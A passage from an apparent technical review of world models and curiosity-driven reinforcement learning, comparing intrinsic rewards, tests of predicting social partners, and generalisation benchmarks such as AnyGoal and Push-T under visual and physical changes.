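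| What the model inferred | Agent that acted at random | Curious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed, no object within reach | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Forward speed, object within reach | 90.4% | 95.9% |
| Force on the object | 42.1% | 51.1% |
| Twist on the object | 41.3% | 43.2% |

Both models were tested on new trajectories from the random policy that had generated the first agent's training data. The curious agent's model had been trained on data from a different policy, but it still did better whenever an object was within reach. The random agent had encountered such situations in only one frame in 250. A model can therefore do badly on data from its own behaviour policy when researchers select rare events for the test.

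The curious agent did almost as well on the easy examples, although it spent far less of its time on them. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), a shorter companion paper by the same team, reports a similar pattern with a slightly larger loss. On forward speed with no object within reach, the curious agent scored 92.3% against 94.2%.

These scores are limited evidence about prediction, because a model can infer a push to the left from images of a cone sliding left without being able to predict how far a given push would move it. The images also contain no information about some forces. If the agent presses an object straight down into the floor, for example, nothing moves.

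### Partners that move by themselves

The objects in that room stayed still unless something hit them. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) surrounds its agent with things that move on their own. The agent stands in the middle of a room and can only turn. Each quarter of the room contains a few ordinary objects and one or two plain spheres that follow a fixed program, and the agent can see only one quarter at a time.

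Some spheres stay still, shuttle between two points or wander at random. The others behave more like animals or people:

- A reacher visits the objects in its quarter one after another.
- A chaser pursues a runner, which escapes when it comes too close to the edge.
- An imitator copies another sphere's path after a delay.
- A peekaboo sphere hides when the agent looks at it, peeks out if the agent keeps looking, and returns to the open when the agent looks away.

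Each of these four behaviours has a predictable version and a partly random one, which makes eight conditions.

The simulator gives the world model the coordinates of whatever is in view. Researchers call this kind of input, which consists of true physical variables instead of images, an oracle state. The model uses recent coordinates and the agent's own turns to predict where the spheres will go.

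Kim and colleagues compared five intrinsic rewards. The surprise reward, which they call adversarial, is the model's current prediction error. Disagreement is the variance among the predictions of several separately trained models. Random network distillation (RND) rewards novelty. It trains one network to match the outputs of another with fixed random weights, and the reward is the trained network's error, which stays high on inputs unlike those it has trained on. The last two, δ-progress and γ-progress, reward learning progress, measured as the error of an older version of the model minus the error of the current one. The older version is a copy from a fixed number of updates ago in δ-progress and a running average of all past versions in γ-progress. A randomly moving sphere should bring no lasting progress reward because neither version can predict it, and a motionless sphere brings none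 once both versions can predict it.

Each behaviour had its own test, in which a fixed program controlled the agent's gaze. For peekaboo, the agent looked at the sphere until it hid and then kept watching, so the sphere hid again each time it peeked out. For the reacher, the ordinary objects appeared in new places, so to pass, a model had to have learned that the reacher heads for the objects rather than memorised its usual paths. In the remaining tests, the agent stared at the spheres. Kim and colleagues left the randomly moving spheres out of the score because their motion contains almost nothing to learn.

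| Reward | Mixed room | Room with three random spheres | Conditions with fixation on random motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| δ-progress | 2.2 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Surprise | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

The first two columns show prediction performance (the inverse of the final error) relative to an agent that turned at random, so a score of 1 means no improvement over that agent. Agents that fixated on random motion collected a lot of data that could not improve their models, and many ended up with worse models than the agent that turned at random.

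The size of γ-progress's lead is uncertain because its average of 7.83 has a standard error of 3.57, and Kim and colleagues plotted only the best five of ten training runs. The tests also contain little that was absent from training. The agent's gaze differs, but the spheres follow the same programs. The reacher test comes closest to a new situation, but its objects had occasionally changed places during training too.

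A companion paper, *Learning in Social Environments with Curious Neural Agents* (Sano, De Freitas and colleagues, 2020), shows that learning to predict these partners depended on using a separate network for each group of spheres that affect one another, such as a chaser and its runner. A model with a single network for all the spheres, trained on the same fixed datasets, did much worse. Sano and colleagues think it picked up chance correlations between unrelated spheres. This fits the theoretical argument that a model can predict new combinations if each variable depends on only a few inputs, but the researchers specified for the model which spheres belonged together.

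This comparison could not include peekaboo. A peekaboo sphere's behavior depends on where the agent looks, so no dataset for it is independent of the agent's policy. The same problem arises with any social partner that reacts to the agent.

### A caregiver that responds to pointing

Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, gave the agent a body and a partner that responds to it. The agent is a virtual infant in a closed room with a virtual caregiver, a pink ball and a green ball. It has two arms, each with a shoulder and an elbow. At each step it takes one of 13 actions: do nothing, turn left or right, move forward or back, or rotate one of the four joints in either direction. It has a 120-degree field of view in front of it. For each thing in view, it receives the position, orientation and velocity, again directly from the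 simulator. It also always receives the position of its own body and whether something has hit its arms.

The caregiver follows a script. At the start of each episode it stands and watches the infant. If the infant faces something with an arm held straight out for five steps, that counts as pointing, and the caregiver starts one of three games:

- **Hide.** If the infant points at the caregiver, the caregiver walks to a spot behind the infant, waits until the infant looks at it, and moves to another spot behind it.
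- **Roll.** If the infant points at the pink ball, the caregiver fetches it, waits for the infant to look, rolls the ball to the infant, and later fetches it again.
- **Chase.** If the infant points at the green ball, the caregiver keeps fetching it and throwing it around the room.

If the infant never points, the caregiver stands still for the whole episode. An episode lasts 2,000 steps, or 200 simulated seconds, and then the room returns to its starting state.

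The world model is a two-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network. It keeps a memory and an estimate of where everything is, including things the infant can no longer see. It needs both because the caregiver's next move depends on what the infant pointed at earlier in the episode. The model trains on 30-step rollouts, and its loss is the squared error on only what was visible.

Five infants each learn a policy from one of the same five intrinsic rewards, and a sixth acts at random. The disagreement reward uses an ensemble of ten small networks. No infant is rewarded for social behaviour itself, so pointing brings a reward only if the game that follows produces surprise, novelty, disagreement or progress.

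### Every model tested on every other agent's life

In the first experiment, each infant trained for 20 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. Doyle and colleagues did three training runs for each reward, differing only in their random seeds. They then drew 2,000 short segments at random from each infant's entire training and tested every infant's model on every other infant's segments. The score was the total loss over a ten-step rollout. They also tested the models on scenarios collected by hand-programmed agents.

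A model may have a high loss on another agent's segments because it has not learned something it could have learned, or because no model of this kind could predict the events. To distinguish these cases, Doyle and colleagues also scored each infant's segments with that infant's own model. Suppose infant A's model has a loss of 10 on infant B's segments. If B's own model has a loss of 2, this type of network can predict most of what happens in them, and A's model has not yet learned to do so. If B's own model has a loss of 9, more of B's experience would hardly have helped A's model.

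B's model is an imperfect reference. The segments came from throughout B's training, so the model had probably trained on many of them, and part of its low loss could come from memory. A high reference loss shows only that this network, with this training, did not learn to predict the events; a better model might predict them.

The infants' lives differed greatly. In the table, the first four columns give the entropy of the infant's location, orientation, arm pose and field of view, on a scale where 100 means the infant spread its time evenly over all possibilities. The last four columns give the percentage of training episodes in which each game began.

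| Reward | Location | Orientation | Arm pose | Things in view | Hide | Roll | Chase | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 93 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| RND | 87 | 98 | 99 | 93 | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Surprise | 45 | 79 | 76 | 71 | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| δ-progress | 40 | 88 | 94 | 80 | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| γ-progress | 38 | 80 | 90 | 74 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Random actions | 5 | 56 | 100 | 62 | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |

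The random infant waved its arms in every possible way but hardly left its starting point. It still started a game in 39% of episodes, because random arm movements sometimes count as pointing.

The infants driven by disagreement and RND had the most varied experience and the best models. Their models predicted the experience of other curious infants with significantly lower loss than the models of the surprise, γ-progress and random infants did. Those other models predicted segments from the disagreement and RND infants poorly, although the models of the infants that had generated the segments predicted them well, so the other models had missed something learnable.

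By contrast, the surprise infant spent most of its time in the Roll game hitting the ball back and forth between its arms. Its segments had the highest average loss of all, and even its own model predicted them badly. Small differences in how an arm meets a ball can lead to very different bounces, even though no sphere in this room moved at random. The surprise reward kept the infant at this one activity.

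The δ-progress infant is an exception to the link between varied experience and good prediction. It also predicted other infants' experience well, although it covered less than half as much of the room by the entropy measure and started games in only 42% of episodes. Doyle and colleagues do not explain why.

Its experience may have been less narrow than the percentages suggest. Chase began in 4% of its episodes, which is about 400 episodes and up to 800,000 steps. That may be enough to learn how a thrown ball moves. But the γ-progress infant had just as many Chase episodes and predicted badly, so the amount of Chase experience can't be the whole explanation. The entropies may also leave out relevant differences in experience. They describe location, orientation, pose and view one at a time, like the marginal supports in the corridor example, so two infants with similar scores may have experienced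 very different combinations.

This ranking of the rewards is almost the reverse of Kim and colleagues' ranking. γ-progress easily did best in their rooms, where randomly moving spheres distracted the other agents, but it did poorly here, where there were no such distractions. The best reward for learning a model therefore depends on the environment. Researchers studied this question in 2026 by comparing 24 intrinsic rewards.

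### When the caregiver rarely responds

The second experiment kept the disagreement reward and varied the caregiver's responsiveness. At the start of each episode, the simulator randomly set whether the caregiver would respond to pointing at all. The chance that it would was 1%, 5%, 20%, 80%, 95% or 99%, fixed for a whole training run of 10 million steps, or 5,000 episodes. Pointing could therefore start a game in about 50 episodes per run with the 1% caregiver and about 4,950 with the 99% caregiver.

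Doyle and colleagues collected one group of test sets from infants with highly responsive caregivers (95% and 99%) and another from infants with unresponsive ones (1% and 5%). They also split each model's error into separate parts for the infant's body, each of the two balls, and the caregiver.

In the test sets with an unresponsive caregiver, the infant mostly experimented with its own body, which was harder to predict than in the other test sets. In the test sets with a responsive caregiver, the balls and the caregiver moved much more and were harder to predict.

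Training with a more responsive caregiver greatly reduced the errors on the balls and the caregiver in the responsive test sets, but increased them only slightly in the unresponsive sets. This pattern held in both halves of training. For the infant's own body, the reductions and increases in error were about equal.

Two features of the set-up probably help explain why training with the more active caregiver barely harms predictions on the unresponsive test sets. First, the caregiver stands still at the start of every episode, so an infant with a responsive caregiver also sees plenty of inactivity, while an infant with an unresponsive caregiver rarely sees a game. Second, the balls and the caregiver seldom move in the unresponsive test sets, so a model can get most steps right by predicting that nothing will change, which leaves little room for large errors.

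This is the only test in the study in which the partner's habits differ between training and test. The infant cannot see in advance whether the caregiver will respond, so after training with the 99% caregiver, even a good model should expect a game when the infant points, and its first prediction will be wrong if the caregiver stands still. A human observer with the same past would make the same mistake. Every infant probably had at least a few episodes of each kind during training, so the experiment tests interactions that were rare in training but not ones that never occurred.

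### How much was new in the caregiver tests

Only the infant's policy and the caregiver's responsiveness changed between training and test. The room, the balls, the starting position and the script stayed the same. The good results therefore support generalisation at grade 2. The tests did not cover a caregiver that introduces a fourth game or a third ball.

The amount of novelty varied within grade 2. Two infants with the same reward but different seeds may have very similar experiences, so testing one's model on the other's segments is close to a grade 1 test. Testing the random infant's model on the RND infant's segments is much harder, because the random infant never saw the Chase game. The average score combines both kinds of test. Doyle and colleagues did not measure how far each segment was from a model's own training data, so the scores do not distinguish between experiences that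 were missing from that data and experiences that were rare in it.

The average also depends on which infants took part. The surprise infants' segments produced the highest losses, so they weigh heavily in the average. Adding ten more infants that bat a ball between their arms would favour models with a lot of experience of batting, and adding ten random infants would favour models that are accurate near the starting point. The hand-programmed scenarios are a useful check because no infant's reward shaped them, and the disagreement infants did well on these too.

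Three seeds per reward is a small sample. Before running their significance tests, Doyle and colleagues removed one high-loss outlier from the surprise and γ-progress results. This lowered the average loss for those rewards, which still did worse, so the removal did not create the gap. But it also reduced the spread of the results, which makes a difference more likely to count as significant.

The task was easier than it would be for a robot with a camera, because the model received exact positions and velocities and did not have to recognise a ball or the caregiver in images. Ten steps also cover only one second of simulated time, during which a walking caregiver mostly continues in the same direction. A model could predict this without knowing which game is under way.

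The loss also ignored anything out of view. In the Hide game, the caregiver spends much of its time behind the infant, and the model's prediction of where the caregiver has gone affects the loss only if the infant turns around during the rollout. In the first experiment, the loss combined the infant's body, the balls and the caregiver, so the winners' advantage may have come largely from the balls. The evidence about the caregiver comes mainly from the second experiment.

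### Partners and opponents the model has not met

Most recent work that tests agents with a new partner measures how well the agent performs rather than how well its model predicts. *MetaMind* (2026) tested teams of agents in a StarCraft benchmark, where each team fights a battle. The researchers replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a separately trained population and allowed the team a few further interactions. MetaMind, which infers other agents' goals and beliefs from their actions, did 2.4 times as well on average as an earlier method called MARIE. This is encouraging for teamwork with new partners, but a team can do better because its policy is more robust, even if it predicts the newcomer no more accurately. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) proposes a world model with a separate representation of the teammate, but its test plan also measures only return and coordination.

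*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) describes StarWM, a model that predicts what a player will observe next after a proposed action. The researchers tested its predictions without retraining on a new map and against an opponent from outside its training data. It still predicted better than the comparison models on most measures of the player's own economy, development and forces. The main exception was a measure of the enemy's side. This suggests that knowledge of the game's rules carried over better than knowledge of the opponent, as one would expect if the new opponent plays differently. The evidence is weak, because the map and the opponent changed together and a StarCraft player sees little of the enemy in any case.

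In both *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* and the caregiver study, an error about another agent may mean that the model wrongly predicted what the agent would choose to do, or that it wrongly predicted the result of that choice. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving the model the actions of all four players in a ball game, so that it only has to predict their combined effect. The model may still make new kinds of error, such as attributing an action to the wrong player, ignoring one player's actions, or confusing the effects of several players' actions. Such a model can be accurate without being able to predict what another player will decide.

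Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, isolate the other half of the problem. Their method, ROTE, predicts only the other agent's next action. It watches the agent for a while and asks a large language model to write many short programs that might explain the behaviour, such as "patrol anticlockwise". It then weights each program λ by how well it fits the observed history h:

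p(λ | h) ∝ p(h | λ) p(λ)

ROTE raises a program's weight each time the program predicts an action correctly and lowers it each time the prediction is wrong. It predicts the next action by running the most probable programs and combining their outputs.

In one test, ROTE was given 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour in a grid world. The same agent then appeared in a different grid world, and ROTE had to predict its next ten actions with the programs and weights it already had. It was less accurate than in the original setting but significantly more accurate than the alternatives. One of these was an LSTM, the type of network Doyle and colleagues used for their world model, trained to imitate recorded behaviour. A program such as "go to the nearest green block" still applies when the blocks and walls are in different places, whereas a network that has learned typical movements in one layout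 may predict poorly in another.

ROTE also predicted the next actions of ten people who acted out the scripts in their own way. Its overall accuracy matched that of human observers, but the observers were much better on some scripts, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

These results show that a partner's behaviour can be predictable in a new place, but not that an agent could learn to predict it from its own experience, because the language model already had a great deal of outside knowledge about routines and programs. The partner was also the same in both places. *PsyWorld* (2026) gives some evidence about new people. Its model learns how a person's state changes as well as how the person behaves, and the researchers tested it on participants who were not in the training data. Learning the state changes was associated with more accurate predictions, though the researchers do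 not claim that the model describes a real psychological mechanism.

### Predicting how a partner will respond to a chosen action

Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, looked for tests of whether models can predict how a person will respond to different actions, such as what a cook will do if a kitchen robot waits or if it moves forward. They classified 113 works published from 1999 to 2026 and checked whether the main evaluation in each met three conditions: the system or the experimenter chose the action, a real person responded, and the researchers compared the model's forecast with that response.

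| What the main evaluation measured | Works |
|---|---|
| What another agent currently thinks or feels | 25 |
| Whether the system achieved its goal | 40 |
| What follows actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a person responded to an assigned action | 9 |

The other seven works had no evaluation that fitted these categories. Of the nine in the last row, only two also scored a suitable forecast. One was a 2014 study of an educational game, which predicted what learners would do after a randomly chosen teaching action. The other was a 2020 study of how much people trust a robot after watching it succeed or fail. Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in 25 works on language models and found none that met all three conditions. Their sample does not show how common such tests are in the field, because both positive cases were found only in a later, targeted search.

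The difference between recorded and assigned actions matters because people choose their actions for reasons the record may omit. A negotiator may make a concession because the other side already looks ready to agree. A model trained on transcripts could learn that agreement follows concessions, even where a concession would have no effect. In Jiang and Wang's notation, the record gives P(Y | h, a), the probability of response Y after history h and action a, but a planner needs P(Y | h, do(a)), the probability of Y if the system itself sets the action to a.

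A reinforcement-learning agent that trains on its own data has an advantage here. The virtual infant's policy chooses actions using only what its world model has taken in, so no hidden factor influences both the infant's choice and the caregiver's response. The infant's data therefore show the results of actions it has tried, but predicting what untried actions would do remains a problem.

The peekaboo test of Kim and colleagues already has two of the three features that Jiang and Wang ask for, and lacks only the third, a human. The researchers chose where the agent would look, and they scored the model's prediction of how the sphere would respond.

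Jiang and Wang also propose two baselines that would make the caregiver tests more informative. One predicts the partner's response from the history alone, and the other from the action alone. If a full model does no better than the first, the test has not shown that the model learned how the agent's action affects the response. The caregiver moves for many steps at a time without any input from the infant, so a model that didn't receive the infant's actions might score nearly as well over one second as one that had learned the effect of pointing. Doyle and colleagues compared infants with different rewards and different caregivers, but all their models received the infant's actions, so the comparison did not include a history-only baseline.

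## Experiments that recombine familiar states and actions or change the environment

The caregiver experiments tested each model on other agents' experience but did not control how far that experience departed from the model's own training data. Nam and colleagues built the AnyGoal benchmark to control this. Each model trains on expert trajectories for one goal and is then tested on trajectories for another goal in the same environment. The rules of motion and the ranges of positions, angles and actions stay the same. Only the combinations of these values change, so AnyGoal is a grade 3 test. Other experiments go beyond the training values by changing colours, friction or the layout of walls.

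### Eight new goals in four familiar environments

AnyGoal starts from four simulated tasks that world-model researchers already use. It adds eight variants, with 400 test episodes each.

| Base task | Variant without object contact | Variants with object contact |
|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom:** go through a gap in a wall to a target in the other room | **TR-Route:** follow a triangular route | None |
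| **Push-T:** push a T-shaped block onto a target | **Avoid-T:** go to a corner without touching the block | **Stack-T:** lay the block over the target the wrong way round, so that they form a plus sign. **Anti-goal:** push the block away from the target to a corner |
| **Insert-Peg:** use a robot arm to put a peg into a slot | **Avoid-Peg:** move the arm around the slot without touching the peg | **Extract-Peg:** pull the peg out and carry it elsewhere |
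| **Cube:** pick up a cube and put it somewhere else | **Cube-Hop:** move the gripper from point to point while turning it | **Cube-Diagonal:** grip the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces |

In Push-T, the expert moves toward the block whenever the two are far apart. The data therefore contain few examples of the agent moving away from a distant block, which are common in Avoid-T. A model that has learned how the agent moves across an open floor should predict the agent's movement in Avoid-T accurately.

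Nam and colleagues checked that each variant stays within the values that occur in training. They divided the states and actions into small groups of variables. For Push-T, these are the agent's position, the block's position, the block's angle and the action. Each group had to pass three checks:

- **Range.** At least 99% of the test values lie between the lowest and highest training values.
- **Distance from the mean.** At least 95% of the test values are as close to the training mean as the closest 99% of training values. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely the data spread in each direction.
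- **Density.** Nam and colleagues estimated how densely the training data fill each region. At least 95% of the test values must lie where the density reaches a level that 99% of training values also reach.

The density check can catch gaps that the other two miss. If an agent always walked in a ring around a table, the centre would be within range and close to the mean, but no data would come from there. Every group passed in all eight variants. The range check excluded angles, because where a circle's numbering starts is arbitrary.

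Another density estimate measures how unusual the combinations are. It joins the action, the agent's state and the objects' state into one vector, with 4 numbers in TwoRoom, 7 in Push-T, 18 in Cube and 33 in Insert-Peg. The score is the share of a variant's vectors that lie where the density of the training data meets a threshold, which is set so that 99% of training vectors pass. A much lower share means that the variant's combinations were rare in training. The estimate is rough for Insert-Peg, because no dataset fills a space with 33 dimensions. It also doesn't distinguish rare combinations from absent ones.

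### How the models performed

Five of the models work from images. LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model have nearly the same design, but the latter's training requires the latent vectors to contain enough information to work out which action the agent took. DINO-WM predicts the features computed by DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large image collection. DriftWorld and IRASim generate video frames. Three other models receive oracle states instead of images.

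Nam and colleagues measured rollout error and success in model-predictive control. Each planning task started from a state in a test trajectory, and the goal was the state that trajectory reached 25 steps later. The planner searched with the cross-entropy method, using 30 rounds of 300 action sequences each. It then carried out all 25 actions before planning once more. This is demanding because the planner can't use new observations to correct the model's predictions during those 25 steps.

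The table compares LeWorldModel with a model that uses the same type of predictor, a transformer, but receives oracle states. Success rates are for the base task first, then the variant. The error ratio is the prediction error over five steps on the variant, divided by the same error on the base task.

| Variant | Oracle model: success | Oracle model: error ratio | LeWorldModel: success | LeWorldModel: error ratio |
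|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route | 100% → 100% | 0.05 | 89% → 81% | 1.1 |
| Avoid-T | 93% → 100% | 1.2 | 85% → 27% | 1.4 |
| Avoid-Peg | 74% → 92% | 1.5 | 27% → 28% | 6.8 |
| Cube-Hop | 30% → 95% | 14 | 31% → 7% | 23 |
| Stack-T | 93% → 71% | 476 | 85% → 46% | 8.0 |
| Anti-goal | 93% → 81% | 52 | 85% → 57% | 4.8 |
| Extract-Peg | 74% → 17% | 54 | 27% → 6% | 4.4 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 30% → 19% | 940 | 31% → 27% | 1.7 |

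With oracle states, planning succeeded at least as often on the contact-free variants as on the base tasks. On every variant with contact, its success rate fell, by between 11 points (Anti-goal) and 57 points (Extract-Peg). The other two oracle models followed the same pattern. A likely reason is that an action has much the same effect anywhere on an open floor, so a model can apply what it learned in one place to another. When the agent pushes a block, the effect also depends on where and at what angle the agent touches it.

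The largest error ratios exaggerate the models' failures because the starting errors were so small. On Push-T, the oracle transformer's error was about 0.000005. It rose 476-fold on Stack-T, but only to 0.002, and the planner still succeeded 71% of the time. A large starting error can also make the ratio misleadingly low. The oracle version of DriftWorld had about 900 times the transformer's error on Cube, and its error then fell by 42% on Cube-Diagonal.

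The variants also differ from the base tasks in difficulty. Moving a gripper through open space is easier than moving a cube, which helps explain why the oracle model's success rose from 30% to 95% on Cube-Hop even though its error rose 14-fold. Pulling a peg out and carrying it away may be harder than inserting it. Doyle and colleagues could estimate how predictable an infant's experience was by scoring it with that infant's own model. AnyGoal allows no such estimate, because every model trains only on the base tasks. Some of the loss on the contact variants may therefore come from harder tasks rather than from unfamiliar combinations.

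### What the oracle states isolate

An image-based model can fail because its encoder represents an image incorrectly. This may happen when a familiar agent position and a familiar block position combine to make an image unlike any in training. A model given oracle states has no image encoder, so if it fails too, at least part of the problem lies in learning or applying the dynamics. If it succeeds where an image-based model trained on the same trajectories fails, those trajectories must have contained enough information for the task.

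Avoid-T is the clearest case. All three oracle models succeeded at least 99% of the time. Among the image-based models, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 85% on Push-T to 27% on Avoid-T, DINO-WM's from 74% to 11% and DriftWorld's from 43% to 0%. IRASim's success rate could not fall much, because it was only 5% on Push-T.

Yet prediction error on Avoid-T rose by only 42% for LeWorldModel and 14% for DINO-WM, and it fell by 29% for DriftWorld. One possible reason is that the error score uses only the actions in the test trajectories. A planner tries thousands of other sequences and picks the one with the best predicted result, which may look best only because the model is wrong about it. Another is that the planner judges each result by its distance from the goal in the model's prediction space. If that distance depends mostly on the large block, a plan that leaves the small agent in the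 wrong place can still look good.

The Sensorimotor World Model's success rate stayed at 85% on Avoid-T. This suggests that training the encoder to retain the effects of actions helps, although the model also receives a different number of past frames from LeWorldModel. The advantage did not extend to tasks involving contact, where the model's success rate fell to 32% on Stack-T and from 70% to 24% on Extract-Peg.

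Nam and colleagues conclude that image-based models lose more performance than oracle models when the goal changes. The Push-T results clearly show this, but results in the other environments are less consistent. On Extract-Peg, the oracle transformer lost about three quarters of its successes, as much as any image-based model that had done reasonably well on the base task. On Cube itself, the Sensorimotor World Model reached 73% and DINO-WM 60%, compared with 30% for the oracle transformer. True physical variables are therefore not always the best input for planning. The oracle planner tries to match all 15 gripper and cube variables, including the gripper's velocity and the cube's orientation, which don't affect whether an attempt counts as a success.

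TwoRoom separates prediction from planning most clearly. Only the agent's position changes, and every position on the new route is familiar, so the images are too. Over 25 steps, all five image-based models predicted TR-Route at least as well as the base task, with error ratios from 0.94 down to 0.01. Yet planning got worse for three of them: LeWorldModel fell from 89% to 81%, DriftWorld from 90% to 73% and IRASim from 76% to 62%. The other two stayed at 100%, as did the oracle models. Nam and colleagues suggest that a learned latent space can distort the distances that a planner relies on. This can't explain DriftWorld's loss, because in TwoRoom DriftWorld predicts and plans directly in pixels. But pixel distance barely distinguishes a near miss from a distant one, because once two small dots no longer overlap, moving them further apart hardly changes the difference between the images.

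### Testing whether the model responds to actions

To look for signs that a model ignores actions and predicts the expert's usual next state instead, Nam and colleagues took a state s from the training data and replaced the recorded action a with each action a′ from a fixed set A. They then measured how much the model's internal representation φ changed:

S(s) = (1/|A|) Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖, summed over all a′ in A

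A model that ignores actions scores 0. In TwoRoom and Push-T, the set of actions was a 3 × 3 grid of movements, including no movement. Choosing the set was harder in Insert-Peg because its actions are motor commands, so Nam and colleagues searched the dataset for nine commands that moved the hand to nine evenly spaced points.

The score was lower in the parts of each environment where the expert's goal largely determined its actions. In TwoRoom, for example, the expert tends to head for the gap in the wall, and in Push-T it approaches the block before pushing it. This pattern is consistent with the model relying partly on the expert's habits.

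A low score does not necessarily mean a wrong prediction, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge. If a robot is stuck in a corner, most actions leave it where it is, and an accurate model should predict the same result for all of them. This may explain some of the low-scoring regions. Inside TwoRoom's narrow gap, for example, the walls block sideways movement, so the action matters less. To tell whether the model is wrong or the action matters little, researchers could make the same substitutions in the simulator and compare how much the true next state changes. A high score doesn't prove accuracy either, since a model's prediction can change a lot with the action and still be wrong.

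### Changes of colour, size and shape

The stable-worldmodel platform changes one property of an environment at a time, such as the colour of a block, and holds it fixed throughout the episode. Maes and colleagues trained three models on expert trajectories and used the platform to test them on Push-T. In the standard test, with starting states and goals taken from expert trajectories, LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time, DINO-WM 92% and PLDM 78%.

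For the tests with changed properties, the starting states and goals came from a random policy's trajectories. Even with the environment unchanged, this cut success to 50.8% for LeWorldModel and PLDM and to 20% for DINO-WM. The table shows the results when one property also changed.

| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Agent's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
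| Block's colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Target marker's colour | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Target marker's position | 32% | 18% | 4% |
| Agent's size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block's size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Block's shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Agent's velocity | 16% | 16% | 14% |

Changing an object's colour or the position of a marker on the floor does not affect how anything moves. LeWorldModel and PLDM lost more than half of their successes after most of these changes, so the cause must lie in how they encode images. DINO-WM's pretrained features were robust to changes in the colour of the agent, block or marker, but the model had already lost most of its successes when the random policy's trajectories replaced the expert's. Changes in size and shape are harder to interpret because they affect both how the agent and block look and how they touch.

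Maes and colleagues also tested LeWorldModel on backgrounds from around the colour wheel. Planning worked best on backgrounds close to the original white, and success collapsed on strong reds, blues and purples. Green did less harm than other colours, perhaps because the target marker in the training images is green. The researchers suspect that the model relies on particular contrasts between the background and the objects. When they placed solid squares over the image as distractions, the models still worked with a few squares but failed quickly as the number grew.

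The platform can also change lighting, mass, gravity and friction, but Maes and colleagues' Push-T experiments did not include these.

### Pretrained vision networks as a remedy

If encoders trained on one task misread new colours, encoders pretrained on millions of varied images might do better. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) tested this with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced most of each agent's encoder with a frozen pretrained vision network and trained a single linear layer on top of it, along with the rest of the agent. For comparison, they also trained agents that learned the whole encoder from scratch.

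The ten tasks included balancing a pole, stacking cubes with a robot arm and picking up objects in a 3D room. In most of them, Schneider and colleagues varied the colours, and often the sizes, of things in the scene. The agents trained on 80% of the variations and were tested on the remaining 20%. In two robot-arm tasks, training and testing instead used different sets of objects and positions.

Agents that learned from scratch usually did better on the held-out variations than agents with pretrained encoders, and in most cases learned at least as fast. Even an encoder pretrained on images from the tasks themselves did worse than one learned from scratch. Among the pretrained encoders, those trained on more diverse data tended to do better on the held-out variations. Training on language as well as images did not clearly help.

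To find out why, Schneider and colleagues measured the world models' errors on 200 trajectories of a pendulum task. With pretrained networks, the world models predicted the next latent state about as accurately, but predicted rewards less accurately. Across encoders, the correlation between latent prediction error and return under shift was only −0.22, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4). The correlation between reward error and return under shift was −0.66 (p = 0.004). The pretrained features may lack the information needed to predict reward, since the networks never trained on rewards. This evidence is indirect because the errors were measured on the pendulum task and the returns on other tasks.

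These results apply to agents that learn from rewards. DINO-WM, which does not use rewards, had mixed results in AnyGoal. It failed at Avoid-T, but its success rate rose from 60% to 89% on Cube-Hop and fell only to 55% on Cube-Diagonal.

### Hidden weights, new surfaces and the limits of a fair test

A change in mass or friction alters the transition function itself. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm that planned with a pretrained latent world model had to push a box forward to a line without turning it more than about 25 degrees. In one test, a hidden weight shifted the box's centre of mass to the right. In another, a cloth under half of the track made the friction uneven.

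| Condition | Frozen model, simulation | Frozen model, real robot | Adapted model, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary box and table | 85.3% | 86.7% | Not tested |
| Hidden weight | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Cloth under half the track | Not tested | 3.3% | 100% |

For the last column, Suliga and colleagues let the robot make three attempts, which produced only 24 frames of data. They left the original network unchanged and trained small additional networks to correct its predictions, using the differences between predicted and observed frames.

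In simulation, they also trained a correction on the ordinary box and applied it to the weighted one. For the side camera, it reduced prediction error 95% as much as the correction trained on the weighted box did, and for the wrist camera, 72% as much. But only 6% of attempts succeeded with it, compared with 72% with the correction trained on the weighted box. Most of the drop in error therefore had little to do with the weight, but the small remaining part was crucial for pushing the box straight. The correction trained on the weighted box also lowered success on the ordinary box from 85% to 54%.

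The frozen model's 0% is weak evidence of how well it had learned the dynamics. The test was unfair because the weighted box looks exactly like the ordinary one, so the model could not tell from the box's appearance that it was heavier. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) reports that when the current images do not reveal a property such as mass or friction, a model's predictions tend towards what was typical in training.

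Letting the model observe the new conditions first is one way to address the objection that such tests are too demanding. The *PhysiCalWorld* model receives a short clip of interaction with the new scene and needs no retraining. *T2-z* (2026) describes tests with altered friction, gravity and mass in which the model first gets a single trajectory of random actions, or two for puzzles such as which way an unevenly loaded dumbbell will tip. If these observations were informative, a model that still fails has missed something it could have inferred.

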